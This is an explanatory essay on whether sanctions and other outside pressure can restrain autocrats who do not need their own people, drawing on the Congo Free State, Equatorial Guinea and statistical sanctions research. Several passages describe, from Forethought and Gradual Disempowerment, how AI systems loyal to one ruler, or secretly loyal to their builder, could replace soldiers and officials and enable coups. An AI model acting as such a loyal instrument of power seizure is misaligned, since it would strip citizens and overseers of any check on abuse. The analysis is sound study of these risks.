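# Can outside pressure restrain autocrats who do not need their own people?

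## What can outsiders threaten when a ruler does not need his own people?

State killing is the deliberate killing of civilians by a government or by forces acting for it. Other countries can respond with sanctions, which are economic or diplomatic penalties that states or international bodies impose to change a government's conduct. They can also publicise the killing, withdraw aid, stop selling weapons or, rarely, send troops. Unless these measures remove the ruler or physically stop his forces, they work only if he decides that he loses more from the killing than he gains.

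How much a ruler has to lose depends partly on his domestic dependence, the extent to which he needs the people he rules for labour, taxes, soldiers, officials or consent. A ruler whose budget comes from taxes on wages and factories needs people to turn up for work, while one who sells oil to foreigners needs far fewer of them. Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence could reduce the number much further. If it did, outsiders could no longer put pressure on a ruler by hurting the people he relies on.

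### Why rulers have needed their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served human interests largely because they could not run without human beings. Citizens do the work of the economy and the administration, pay the taxes and fill the army. Drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, the paper attributes part of the growth of responsive government to this need, because a state that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the state's unspoken dependence on its citizens may give them more influence than elections do. Even tax collection relies on most people complying without constant force.

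Autocrats can do without fair elections, but they still need people to staff the police, the intelligence services and the army. This limits them in two ways. A ruler cannot do too much harm to the part of the population his security forces come from, because those forces could overthrow him or stand aside while somebody else does. Soldiers can also refuse an order, individually or as whole units. This second limit is the more immediate check on state killing, because a massacre has always needed people willing to carry it out.

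Rulers already depend less on their people in rentier states, which live largely on outside income such as oil revenue and tax their citizens little. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people who pay no taxes engage less in politics, and the ruler can spend the oil money on keeping social elites and the military loyal. He still depends on a few thousand officers, officials and relatives, whom he must keep paying, but no longer on millions of taxpayers.

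Some evidence links this condition to mass killing. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) presents a formal model of when groups in conflict resort to mass killing. The model predicts it most often where natural resource rents are large, society is polarised, institutions constrain how groups share the rents, and labour is unproductive. Rents and labour productivity matter because killing people removes their labour but does not reduce what an oil well yields. The paper also tests the model on data for countries and for ethnic groups, and reports that the results confirm the role of oil, gas and diamonds. This finding fits the account of domestic dependence but does not prove it, because such data cannot fully separate the ruler's reduced need for workers from other effects of oil, which also gives armed groups something to fight over.

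AI could also reduce the remaining needs. If AI systems did most of the work in an economy, a government could tax their output and would have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated, healthy or content. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could extend surveillance and make military units more autonomous, perhaps enough for a state to predict unrest and stop it before it exerts any pressure. They also point out that a ruler might prefer such systems to officials because systems he controls do not build power bases of their own or challenge him out of conviction.

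*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, applies similar reasoning to the seizure of power. Dictators today rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can withhold cooperation. AI systems loyal to a single person could do all of their work. Strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their force, and once in power the ruler could replace even the supporters who had helped him get there. A coup would not require automating the whole army, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening.

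The argument concerns systems that did not exist when Forethought published it in April 2025. It assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, and robots that can replace soldiers. The report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot then cost about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, though it adds that robots still needed significant technical progress to match people at all tasks. Forethought also expects pressure for military AI to obey the law as well as its commander. The report warns of a separate danger, that whoever builds a military AI might secretly make it loyal to himself. A ruler who dismissed his generals could come to depend on his engineers, at least until AI systems did the engineering too.

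### Indirect and direct leverage

Indirect leverage is outside pressure that works by hurting people at home whose support the ruler needs. Most economic pressure is meant to work this way. A ban on a country's exports or on lending to it closes factories, raises prices and empties businessmen's accounts, but it rarely makes the ruler himself go hungry. The governments that impose it hope that the people it hurts will either press their own government to change course or replace it. For this to work, the harm has to reach people whose support the ruler needs, they have to blame him more than the foreigners who caused it, they have to be able to act together, and he has to prefer giving in to putting them down.

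In Iran, sanctions contributed to hardship and protest, but the government still had people who would fire on the protesters. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022), which funds research on violence, describes how more than a decade of American-led sanctions over the nuclear programme brought economic distress and a falling currency. People in many cities protested over economic conditions, commonly blaming both the sanctions and the government's own economic failures, and regime forces often responded with violent crackdowns. These sanctions targeted a nuclear programme, not state killing, so the case offers little evidence about whether sanctions can stop massacres. It does show that economic pain can produce unrest that a government then kills to suppress.

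Sanctions on named individuals are usually less direct than they look, because they still put pressure on the ruler through somebody else. A travel ban on a general or a freeze on a businessman's foreign account spares the public, but it works only if the ruler needs that person and cannot easily make up the loss.

Direct leverage is pressure on what the ruler himself needs: foreign money, goods and arms, or his own safety. Customers can stop buying the state's oil, suppliers can stop shipping ammunition, and a foreign army may be able to remove him from office. None of these actions requires his subjects to do anything.

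One measure can use both kinds of leverage, and the mix depends on how a regime funds itself. *Dealing with tyranny* (Escribà-Folch and Wright, 2010) argues that monarchies and personalist regimes, where power rests with one man more than with a party or an army, rely heavily on foreign aid and trade taxes to fund patronage. Sanctions cut off that income, so the ruler can no longer pay his supporters. Single-party and military regimes respond by raising other taxes and spending more on repression and buying people off. In the paper's data from 1960 to 1997, personalist rulers were more likely to lose office under sanctions, though this does not show that sanctions made rulers kill fewer people.

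This argument implies that a ruler's dependence on his own people can also protect him from outside pressure, because a regime that can tax its population can fall back on those taxes when foreign money stops. A ruler who lives on foreign money needs his subjects less but is more exposed to the customers and patrons who supply it. Oil therefore reduces his subjects' leverage but often leaves that of foreigners in place. A ruler who needs neither his people nor the outside world would be harder to restrain. Whether AI could put a ruler in that position depends on what his country would still have to import.

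### A formula for the outside cost of killing

A rough formula helps to keep these quantities apart. Before ordering a killing, a ruler who thought only about foreign reactions might expect it to cost him

**p × (d × H + F + S)**

Here p is the chance that outside pressure comes, and d is the ruler's domestic dependence, from 0 (he needs nobody at home) to 1 (he needs everyone the pressure would hurt). H is the harm the pressure does to groups at home, F is what he personally loses in foreign money, goods and arms, and S is the risk to his office or his life. Indirect leverage is d × H, and direct leverage is F + S.

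As an invented example, suppose p is 0.5, H is 8, F is 2, S is 1, and the ruler gains 3 by killing.

| Ruler | d | F | Expected outside cost | More than his gain of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs his people | 1 | 2 | 0.5 × (8 + 2 + 1) = 5.5 | Yes |
| Does not need his people, still needs foreigners | 0 | 2 | 0.5 × (0 + 2 + 1) = 1.5 | No |
| Needs neither | 0 | 0 | 0.5 × (0 + 0 + 1) = 0.5 | No |

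The threat deters only the ruler who needs his people. With these numbers, deterrence fails once d drops to 0.375, well before the ruler becomes fully independent. Even if outsiders made their pressure certain, raising p to 1, they would not deter the other rulers. The ruler who needs only foreigners would face a loss of 3, which only equals his gain, and the ruler who needs neither foreigners nor his own people would face a loss of 1. Because d and F are both zero for this last ruler, outsiders can threaten only his office or life, and to deter him at even odds they would have to raise that danger from 1 to more than 6.

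A single value of d hides how much more rulers need some groups than others. Suppose a ruler needs his officers completely (d = 1) and ordinary households hardly at all (d = 0.1), and sanctions cost the officers 2 and the households 6. The indirect part of the threat is then 2.6 instead of 8, and the total expected cost is 2.8, just short of what he gains. If he makes the households cover all of the officers' losses, the indirect part falls to 0.8 and the total to 1.9. Davis (2019) models this problem in *Targeted Sanctions and Redistribution* and finds that where a state can move money between groups cheaply, targeted sanctions lead it to compensate the people they hit. They have an advantage over broad sanctions only where something limits that redistribution, such as a weak capacity to tax and spend.

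The formula also leaves out the harm that killing can do to a ruler at home, whatever foreigners do. He loses workers, regiments may mutiny, and relatives of the dead may take up arms. These harms also tend to shrink as d falls, so a ruler who stops needing his people loses an internal reason for restraint at the same time as outsiders lose their indirect leverage. His gain from killing may also be much larger than 3. A ruler who believes he will be overthrown unless he carries out a massacre may accept almost any economic loss. His decision also depends on his own estimate of p, which may be much lower than the p outsiders intend.

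### How anyone could tell whether pressure worked

It is hard to tell whether outside pressure restrained a ruler, because nobody can observe what he would have done without it. A massacre that a threat prevented leaves no deaths to count and often no written record, and a ruler who backs down has good reason to deny that foreigners forced him to. When killing stops after sanctions begin, the sanctions may have stopped it, but the army may also have won, or the intended victims may have fled.

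Comparing governments under pressure with governments left alone does not solve the problem, because outsiders mainly put pressure on the governments that already behave worst. The resulting distortion is called the selection effect. Suppose outsiders put pressure on the 20 most dangerous of 100 governments. Without pressure, 10 of those 20 would have killed on a large scale, but the pressure stops 4 of them, leaving 6. Among the 80 governments left alone, 4 kill on a large scale. A simple comparison shows mass killing by 30 per cent of the governments under pressure and 5 per cent of the rest. This makes the pressure seem to increase killing, although it cut the number of targeted governments that killed by two fifths.

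Lists of imposed sanctions are also biased by selection. If a ruler gives in to the threat of sanctions, nobody imposes them and the case is never listed, so the list overrepresents rulers who had already resisted the threat. The bias can also run the other way if governments prefer to pressure weak countries that would have given in to almost anything.

Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing governments that looked equally dangerous before the pressure began, or by estimating how likely each was to become a target and adjusting for that. Escribà-Folch and Wright used models with a correction of this kind. These methods have trouble with differences that researchers cannot observe. For example, foreign intelligence services may have learned before the sanctions came that a ruler had privately decided to order killings. Detailed histories of single cases can sometimes help by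 showing what a ruler knew and when he changed his orders, but they depend on good records, which secretive governments seldom make available.

The kind of success a study measures also matters. Outside pressure might prevent killing from starting, reduce the number of people killed, or end a campaign sooner. Sanctions imposed after a massacre cannot have prevented it, though they may deter another ruler from committing one. A fall in recorded deaths may also be misleading if the government has switched from shooting its opponents to starving them in prison, or has handed the killing to a militia whose victims nobody attributes to the government.

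The ruler's calculation also changes once the killing begins. Beforehand, he weighs everything he expects to gain against all the bad consequences he expects. After that, only the consequences he can still avoid by stopping give him a reason to stop. Sanctions that will stay in place whatever he does next no longer discourage further killing. If he expects a trial or a coup as soon as he loosens his grip, the danger that might have deterred him at the start becomes a reason to carry on.

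## Has outside pressure ever stopped a ruler who lived off exports or foreign patrons?

King Leopold II of Belgium, rather than the Belgian state, owned the Congo Free State, roughly the present Democratic Republic of the Congo, from 1885 to 1908. He never visited it, and its people had no say in how he ran it. But he needed other governments to recognise his title, Belgians to lend him money, and Europeans to buy what his agents shipped home. Foreign and Belgian pressure eventually made him give the territory up, so his case gives some idea of how outsiders can restrain a ruler whose subjects cannot.

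### Rubber and forced labour in the Congo

The Congo Free State was close to bankruptcy until about 1890, when the pneumatic tyre created a boom in demand for rubber. Leopold's government claimed nearly all the land and either collected the rubber itself or let companies do so, usually holding half their shares. Income from the state's lands rose from about 150,000 francs in 1890 to more than 18 million in 1901. Herbert Samuel, a Liberal MP, told the House of Commons in May 1903 that one company had paid yearly dividends of 245 to 470 per cent (Hansard, *Congo Free State*).

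The rubber came from wild vines, so Leopold needed large numbers of Congolese to gather it. He took their labour as a tax. In the territory of one large company, each man usually owed three to four kilos of dried rubber a fortnight. Armed sentries there enforced the quotas by flogging people, taking hostages and killing. Leopold's army, the Force Publique, burned villages that resisted. Some soldiers cut off their victims' hands to account for the cartridges they had fired.

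Samuel said that officials had also forced 11,000 of the army's 16,000 men to enlist, and that they sent such men 500 or 600 miles away to serve among strangers. Serving far from home presumably made the soldiers more willing to fire on villagers, although some units mutinied.

Leopold therefore did need Congolese workers, but that need did little to restrain him. A ruler's need for workers protects them only if they can refuse to work, and a man whose wife was held hostage could not. Many people fled instead. Samuel quoted the governor of the French Congo as saying that one company's agents had driven 30,000 people across the river into French territory. In 1896, after reports of floggings and shootings, Britain stopped the Free State from recruiting workers in British West Africa, but Leopold's officials could still conscript Congolese.

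Nobody knows how many people died, because there was no reliable census. Estimates of the fall in population range from 1.2 million to 10 million. Disease was the main direct cause, but killings and fewer births also contributed. Forced labour spread disease and reduced births further by taking people away from their fields and scattering whole villages into the forest, so the regime was responsible for many deaths besides the killings.

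### How Leopold lost his colony

Leopold's title to the Congo could be challenged because it was conditional. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the powers had accepted his claim on the understanding that he would improve the welfare of the Congo's people and let all nations trade there freely. Samuel argued that Britain, as a signatory, could insist on these terms. Leopold's use of forced labour violated the promise on welfare. His rubber monopolies also restricted trade, which gave British merchants a reason to side with the missionaries who reported the atrocities.

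The British government was slow to act. In March 1903 a minister told the Commons that the government was not contemplating joint steps with the other signatories (Hansard, 1903). In May the prime minister, Arthur Balfour, accepted Samuel's resolution asking the government to confer with them, but only after Samuel dropped a passage accusing the Free State of constantly violating treaties, according to a press dispatch in the Evening Star (*Congo Free State*, 1903). In August the foreign secretary, Lansdowne, set out the allegations of forced labour and trade monopolies for the other governments (*Dispatch of Lord Lansdowne to the signatories of the Berlin Act*, 1903). They never called a new conference. France had already begun to copy the concession system in its own part of the Congo.

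Britain also sent its consul, Roger Casement, up the Congo River to investigate. *Correspondence and Report from His Majesty's Consul at Boma* (Casement, 1904) gave the campaign official evidence, including villagers' accounts of killing and mutilation. The Free State disputed many of his statements. Also in 1904, the journalist E. D. Morel, with Casement's encouragement, founded the Congo Reform Association, which spread such evidence through newspapers, pamphlets and public meetings in Britain. An American counterpart was founded later.

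Leopold responded by appointing his own commission of inquiry, which confirmed much of Casement's report in 1905. Belgian critics could now cite a source that nobody could dismiss as British propaganda. They also had a legal way to act, because the Belgian parliament had lent Leopold 25 million francs in 1890, when he was short of money, in return for the right to annex the Congo. He managed to put off annexation when the option came due in 1901. By then rubber income covered his expenses, so Belgian loans gave parliament little financial hold over him, but it still had the right to annex the territory.

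In December 1906 American newspapers exposed Leopold's secret lobbying in Washington, the US government moved closer to Britain's position, and the Belgian Chamber voted to proceed with annexation. The terms took almost two more years to settle, and during that time the Commons debated a motion, printed in Hansard's *Congo Free State* for 1908, demanding a fundamental change of system under any new owner and promising support for British action, alone or with the other signatories, if the transfer took too long. Belgium annexed the Congo on 15 November 1908.

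These pressures came too close together for anyone to say how much each contributed. Only the Belgian parliament could remove Leopold without a war, but foreign criticism made it harder for Belgium to leave him in control of the Congo. Belgium annexed the Congo five and a half years after the Commons resolution and 18 years after critics first publicly accused his regime of atrocities. Even then, it gave Leopold good terms, taking over the Free State's debts, promising money for his building projects and granting him another 50 million francs.

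Belgian rule ended many of the worst practices of the rubber system, but not compulsory labour. Officials continued to pressure people into working in mines and on public works, later made farmers grow set crops, and used the whip into the 1950s. Britain withheld recognition of the annexation until 1913 to press for further reform. Some of the improvement would probably have come anyway, because gatherers had exhausted many of the wild vines and Asian plantations were producing cheaper rubber.

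### Macías and the absence of foreign pressure

Francisco Macías Nguema became the first president of Equatorial Guinea when it gained independence from Spain in 1968. His government killed an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 or more people in a country of about 300,000, and perhaps a third of the population fled. Cocoa, the main export, collapsed as plantation owners left and Nigeria evacuated its migrant workers in the mid-1970s. Macías then conscripted his own citizens to work the plantations, much as Leopold had done in the Congo.

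His tiny, poor country relied on foreign help, which made him look vulnerable to outside pressure. The Soviet Union, Cuba and China supplied aid and advisers, but none of them made this support depend on how he treated his people. Spain, which knew the country best, classified information about it as an official secret for several years. The United States suspended diplomatic relations in 1976, which did him little harm. The UN Commission on Human Rights considered complaints against his government behind closed doors until 1979.

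Macías's own security forces removed him. In 1979 he ordered the killing of several officers who had asked for unpaid wages, including a brother of his nephew Teodoro Obiang Nguema, a senior military commander. Obiang led a coup in August, and a firing squad executed Macías the following month. Macías had stayed in power despite destroying most of the economy, but he still needed a few armed relatives, and he fell when he made them fear for their lives. Obiang soon brought in Moroccan soldiers to guard him, which made him less dependent on local troops.

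The two cases differ greatly in what foreigners wanted. Britain had treaty rights, merchants with a grievance and a large public campaign. Macías ruled a country that few people abroad knew much about, and during the Cold War several governments preferred to have him as a friend.

### When outside demands make killing more likely

Outsiders can also make things worse by demanding the wrong thing. Esteban and colleagues make this argument in the 2010 working-paper version of *Strategic Mass Killings*, whose model differs somewhat from the 2015 article's. In the 2010 model, two groups compete for power and the winner controls government revenue. That revenue comes from taxes on production and from natural resource income, which takes little labour to earn. The winner has to leave the losing group a share, which shrinks as that group becomes a smaller part of the surviving population. Killing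 or expelling opponents reduces tax income, but it also reduces what the winner has to hand over.

How much the winner owes depends on a fairness parameter, here called λ. At 0 the winner can keep everything, and at 1 each group receives revenue in proportion to its numbers. Threats of rebellion at home can raise λ, and so can foreigners who make aid or trade conditional on fair treatment. Mass killing can pay only if

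**λ > T / (T + E)**

Without resource income the right-hand side is 1, so killing never pays. Low productivity lowers T, which makes the condition easier to meet.

In an invented country of 100,000 people, 60,000 belong to the ruling group, and the government receives 40 in taxes and 60 in oil income. The table compares how much of that revenue the ruling group keeps if it kills nobody and if it kills 20,000 of the other group.

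| Fairness (λ) | Keeps if it kills nobody | Keeps if it kills 20,000 | Does killing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92.0 | 87.4 | No |
| 0.5 | 80.0 | 80.5 | Barely |
| 0.8 | 68.0 | 73.6 | Yes |

In this example, pressure to treat the minority better makes killing them more attractive to the ruling group, because each survivor costs it more.

The model represents the threat of armed intervention as a ceiling, the number of victims at which foreign troops would step in. At a fairness of 0.5, a ruling group gains from killing only if there are more than 10,000 victims, so one that expected intervention at 8,000 would kill nobody. At 0.8 it gains even from small massacres, and the ceiling limits the number of deaths without preventing them. Esteban and colleagues conclude that outsiders who must choose between the two policies should lower the ceiling.

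This conclusion depends heavily on how the model defines fairness. The winner owes the minority a share based on how many of them are left alive, so he gains by killing them. That incentive would disappear if donors based the share on the minority's population before the killing, and it would weaken if they cut off aid after a massacre. The model also assumes that a ruling group cares only about money and that intervention always comes when the ceiling is reached. It does not describe the Congo well, because rubber needed a lot of labour and Leopold's agents killed some people largely to make others work.

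In their working paper, Esteban and colleagues found a link between oil and mass killing in data on countries from 1960 to 2007, even after controlling for civil war, ethnic polarisation, trade and whether killing was already under way. They also found that ethnic minorities whose home territory contained more oil and gas suffered more massacres and forced resettlement from 1996 to 2000. Economically disadvantaged groups also suffered more massacres, which fits the prediction about low productivity. The evidence on national income per person was less consistent.

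There had been only about 50 episodes of mass killing since the Second World War, so a few countries could strongly affect the results. The tests also could not remove lasting differences between countries by comparing each country only with itself over time. The evidence on fairness demands is weaker still. Recent democratisation, used as a rough proxy for those demands, was associated with more refugees but had no clear relationship with mass killing. The warning about aid conditions therefore rests mainly on the theory.

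### Why buyers often leave their leverage unused

In the same model, outsiders could also apply pressure by reducing E. If foreigners stopped buying most of the invented country's oil and its income from oil fell from 60 to 20, killing would no longer benefit the ruling group at a fairness of 0.5. The group would have 45.5 if it killed 20,000 people, against 48 if it killed nobody. The boycott would have to last, or the ruler would have to expect it to, because he compares future income with and without the minority. Other customers would also have to refrain from buying the oil.

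A ruler who lives on foreign money is vulnerable only to the foreigners who provide it, and in Leopold's case most of them were not the people who wanted to stop him. Samuel put the Free State's exports at about £2 million a year, of which £1.86 million went to Belgium and only £11,400 to England. A British boycott would have affected less than 1 per cent of them, so Britain had to use the treaty and put pressure on Belgium instead.

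Esteban and colleagues also found less mass killing in countries that traded more relative to the size of their economies. Fear of losing foreign customers might explain this, but so might other differences between countries that trade a lot and those that do not.

Oil later gave foreigners a reason to tolerate Obiang. In the early 1990s he still needed aid, and donors pressed him into legalising opposition parties, although his police continued to arrest their members. Mobil found a large offshore field in 1995, the year the United States closed its embassy amid budget cuts and quarrels over human rights. By the time it reopened the embassy in 2003, American companies had invested billions of dollars in the country's oil. In 2006 the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, publicly called Obiang a good friend. His government tortured and imprisoned opponents but did not kill on Macías's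 scale, so his case is better evidence of how willing foreigners are to press a ruler than of whether pressure stops massacres.

Obiang still depended on foreigners, who ran the offshore platforms, bought the oil and held much of the money. This gave foreign authorities some direct leverage over his family. In 2004, a US Senate investigation found that Riggs Bank in Washington had handled accounts worth up to $700 million for his government, its officials and their relatives. In 2017, a French court convicted his son of embezzlement. But the son remained vice-president, and Obiang stayed in power.

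## Do sanctions make governments kill less?

The most direct statistical evidence suggests that sanctions do little to slow mass killing once it is under way. *The effect of economic sanctions on the severity of genocides or politicides* (Krain, 2017) examines both kinds of killing from 1976 to 2008, measuring severity on a ranked scale. Politicide is the mass killing of people chosen for their politics, whereas genocide targets national, ethnic, racial or religious groups. Sanctions made the killing neither worse nor better, regardless of how many a government faced, what they cost it, how broad they were, how long they lasted or whether an international organisation imposed them. Threats of sanctions had no effect either, alone or alongside other policies.

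This evidence concerns killing that had already begun, so it cannot show whether fear of sanctions keeps some rulers from starting. It also does not rule out a modest benefit, which the selection effect could hide and which would be hard to detect because mass killings are rare. An average may also hide differences between kinds of killing. According to Peace Science Digest, one group of researchers expected nonmilitary pressure to work better against politicide because they thought political differences left more room for compromise than ethnic ones.

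Few other researchers have studied mass killing directly. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Comprehensive economic sanctions* reviews research on whether broad trade restrictions help prevent atrocities. Of its 44 reports, only 4 deal with mass atrocities, while 41 cover related outcomes such as civilian killings, human rights violations and renewed conflict. An earlier edition, *The Effect of Comprehensive Economic Sanctions on Mass Atrocities and Closely-Related Outcomes*, reviewed 29 reports, 3 of them on mass atrocities. Both editions found mixed results and little evidence about what makes such sanctions work.

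### Sanctions and wider repression

Most statistical studies measure repression in general. Wood (2008), in *A Hand upon the Throat of the Nation*, used data on 157 countries from 1976 to 2001. He measured repression with the Political Terror Scale, which grades countries each year from 1, where torture and political killing are rare, to 5, where the government sets no limits on how it pursues its goals. Cambodia scored 5 in 1976–77 and Rwanda in 1994–95. Wood sorted US and UN sanctions into three levels of severity and estimated how a government already at 4 on the scale would score the following year.

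| Sanctions in place | Chance of moving to level 5 | Chance of improving by one level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 53% |
| US, mild | 7% | 47% |
| US, moderate | 10% | 41% |
| US, comprehensive | 14% | 35% |
| UN, mild | 9% | 43% |
| UN, moderate | 16% | 33% |
| UN, comprehensive | 25% | 24% |

The largest increase is from 5 to 25 per cent, but it is based on a handful of comprehensive UN embargoes, such as those on Rhodesia, Yugoslavia and Iraq. The model behind the table also gives each step up in severity the same weight. When Wood estimated each level of severity separately, the mildest UN sanctions, mainly arms embargoes, had no significant relationship with repression.

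In democracies, by contrast, UN sanctions were associated with less repression, as one would expect if public hardship matters more to a government that needs votes. But Wood did not measure how much governments depended on their own people, and US sanctions were not associated with less repression in democracies.

*Better or worse?* (Peksen 2009) also found that sanctions made governments more abusive, using data from 1981 to 2000 on disappearances, extrajudicial killings, torture and political imprisonment. Sanctions did more harm when they were extensive rather than partial, and when several countries imposed them rather than one. Even sanctions meant to improve human rights backfired. *Economic Sanctions and Political Repression* (Peksen and Drury 2009) reached a similar conclusion about political freedoms.

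These findings do not contradict Krain's, because they measure something else. A government can score worse by torturing or jailing more people without killing more, and political killings can increase without amounting to a massacre.

### Allowing for the choice of targets

Some of this apparent harm could be a selection effect, because pressure falls mainly on the worst governments. Wood tried to correct for this by controlling for earlier repression and, in a further test, by modelling which countries became targets. Sanctions were still associated with more repression.

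*Precision-Guided or Blunt?* (Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2016) centres on this selection effect. Its data cover 1981 to 2011 and include 235 country-years of US sanctions, so a country under sanctions for five years counts five times. The United States cited human rights as a reason for the sanctions in 48 per cent of these country-years.

They estimated two equations together, one predicting which countries the United States would sanction and the other predicting how those countries would treat their people. This allowed for unmeasured causes of both, such as a ruler's private plans. To separate the effect of sanctions from such causes, they needed variables that affect the chance of sanctions but do not otherwise affect human rights. They used a country's distance from Washington, its population's genetic distance from that of the United States (a stand-in for geographical barriers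 such as mountains and seas) and its voting record at the UN. Countries closer to the United States on either measure of distance were more likely to face sanctions, but voting made no clear difference.

In an ordinary regression, countries under sanctions scored about 0.11 standard deviations lower on a measure of basic rights that covers killings, disappearances, torture and political imprisonment. The difference fell to almost zero in a model that accounted for which countries get sanctioned.

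Two years later the same team, joined by Armin Steinbach, used a different model on the same data in *Economic Sanctions and Human Rights* (Gutmann, Neuenkirch and colleagues, 2018). They adjusted for lasting differences between countries, which the 2016 selection model had not done, and assumed that factors such as income affected human rights in the same way whether or not a country was under sanctions. The table compares the two sets of estimates for basic rights, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean more abuse, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 per cent level.

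| US sanctions | 2016 estimate | 2018 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.01 | −0.06 |
| Imposed over human rights | −0.06 | −0.20* |
| Imposed for other reasons | +0.04 | +0.12 |
| Costing the target at least 1% of national income | +0.16* | Not estimated |

The 2018 version found that sanctions imposed over human rights, the kind most relevant to state killing, harmed basic rights. It also found that US sanctions in general reduced political rights, but neither version found that they clearly harmed basic rights.

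The most encouraging result for supporters of sanctions is the improvement under costly sanctions in 2016. It conflicts with Wood and Peksen's finding that harm was greatest where sanctions were most severe. It was also the only significant result for basic rights in separate tests of eleven types of sanctions and targets, and with that many tests, one such result could easily arise by chance.

The correction also has weaknesses. Distance from Washington does not change, so it helps to explain which countries the United States sanctions but not when. Being near the United States might also affect human rights in other ways, such as through military ties that the controls for trade and aid only partly capture. Even so, these papers weaken the claim that sanctions generally make governments more repressive, though they do not show that sanctions make governments less repressive.

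### How sanctions can increase abuse

Wood suggests two reasons a ruler might respond to sanctions with violence. Sanctions leave him less money to reward supporters, who may then desert him, and they cause hardship that brings people into the streets. Saddam Hussein, for example, executed dozens of senior Republican Guard officers in 2000, when Iraq had been under sanctions for a decade. Devpolicy's *The human rights effect of economic sanctions* (2023) adds that rulers may see foreign pressure as a threat to their survival and resist it to avoid looking weak to their supporters.

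Liou, Murdie and Peksen (2021), in *Revisiting the Causal Links between Economic Sanctions and Human Rights Violations*, tested two routes by which sanctions might worsen abuses. They used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. On the first route, sanctions increase dissent and the government represses people in response. On the second, sanctions reduce the government's revenue, so it becomes worse at screening and supervising its police and soldiers, who then commit more abuses. The results supported both routes, and violent dissent mattered most on the first. The evidence that corruption also plays a part was weaker.

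To see how the method divides up an effect, suppose sanctions raise the chance of violent unrest by 20 percentage points, and unrest raises the chance of severe abuse by 30 points. The dissent route then adds 0.2 × 30 = 6 points to the chance of abuse. If sanctions add 10 points in total, the other 4 come through other routes. This division is reliable only if the researchers have accounted for anything else that causes both unrest and abuse. A stolen election, for instance, might provoke sanctions, protests and shootings.

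Both routes would probably weaken under a ruler who had little to fear from dissent and used machines to enforce his orders. A rise in protest would give him less reason to use force than it gives a ruler whom protest can threaten. He might still crush it, because violence would carry little risk for him when nobody could refuse an order. Late wages would also no longer lead to the robbing of civilians, because machines are not paid. Most abuse would then follow from the ruler's own orders or from faults in the machines, although a shortage of money for maintenance and supervision could make such faults more common.

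Sanctions might therefore provoke less abuse from a ruler who does not need his own people than from past governments. They would also be less likely to restrain him, because the unrest and desertions that can provoke a crackdown might also persuade a ruler to give in. Outsiders would have to rely mainly on direct leverage. This is a prediction from the mechanism that these studies could not test, because the governments they covered relied on human enforcers.

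### Sanctions for democracy and human rights

After the UN embargo on Iraq in the 1990s caused severe hardship, Western governments turned towards sanctions against particular people and industries. Asset freezes and travel bans on political elites applied to about a quarter of sanctioned countries in the early to mid-1990s and about 60 per cent in the 2020s. Over the same period, the share under comprehensive sanctions halved to 12 per cent.

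*Re-examining the effects of Western sanctions on democracy and human rights* (2025) tests whether this change produced better results. It covers sanctions that the United States, the European Union or the UN imposed over democracy or human rights from 1990 to 2021. The main analysis follows 60 of the 86 cases in which such sanctions began. It compares each target with countries that were not under such sanctions that year, giving most weight to those with a similar record of coups, disputed elections, protest, conflict and voting at the UN.

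Human rights scores fell by 0.26 in the year sanctions began, on a scale from about −3.5 to 5.5. That is slightly more than the gap between China and Mali in 2021. Three years later the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. The sanctioned countries' scores had also followed a somewhat different path before the sanctions, so some of the decline may have had other causes. The evidence that democracy declined is stronger. Democracy scores fell by 0.06 to 0.08 over the first three years, on a scale from 0 to 1.

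Sanctions over other issues, such as drugs or weapons proliferation, showed no strong effect on either outcome. This resembles the 2018 finding that only sanctions imposed over human rights harmed basic rights. Demands for fair elections may frighten an autocrat more than demands about drugs, because he could lose office if he met them. The selection effect may also explain the difference, because outsiders tend to make such demands just after a coup or a crackdown.

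The results after 2005, when targeted sanctions had become common, were no better than before and possibly worse. Carneiro and Apolinário (2016), in *Targeted Versus Conventional Economic Sanctions*, also found that targeted sanctions harmed human rights much as conventional ones did. Carneiro and Apolinário suggest that sanctions on a leader can make him look weak, which encourages protest and then repression. This could happen even if the sanctions did not hurt ordinary people economically.

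Christian von Soest and Michael Wahman's findings are more encouraging. The Weatherhead Center's *The Underestimated Effect of Democratic Sanctions* introduces their data on sanctions against authoritarian regimes from 1990 to 2010. Gutmann and colleagues report that von Soest and Wahman found sanctions meant to promote democracy were associated with more transitions to democracy, and that sanctions in general had no significant relationship with political repression. A democratic transition might prevent later killings, but these findings do not show that it did.

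Whether sanctions work may also depend on what they demand. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions* (Djankov and Su, 2024) used about 30 years of data and concluded that sanctions work only when their goal is easy to measure. It found that sanctions meant to prevent or end wars had a significant deterrent effect, unlike those over human rights or democratic stability. A demand to stop shelling a city might therefore be easier to enforce than a demand to respect human rights, if observers could see whether the shelling had stopped.

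Who imposes the sanctions may also matter. Corda (2026) argues that democracy sanctions in Africa depend partly on the legitimacy of the countries and organisations that impose them, and distinguishes between those inside and outside the target's own group.

### Threats of sanctions

There is little evidence that threatening sanctions improves human rights more than imposing them does. Krain found that threats did not reduce the severity of mass killing. Wood cites research by Cooper Drury and Yitan Li, who found that American threats against China after the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre did not improve human rights there and may have made matters worse.

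Explicit threats over democracy or human rights rarely brought concessions between 1989 and 2015, according to *Re-examining the effects of Western sanctions on democracy and human rights*. But the paper's data include only open threats. A ruler who decides against a massacre because he expects sanctions may never receive a threat, so the data cannot show how often rulers hold back for this reason.

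### Harm to civilians

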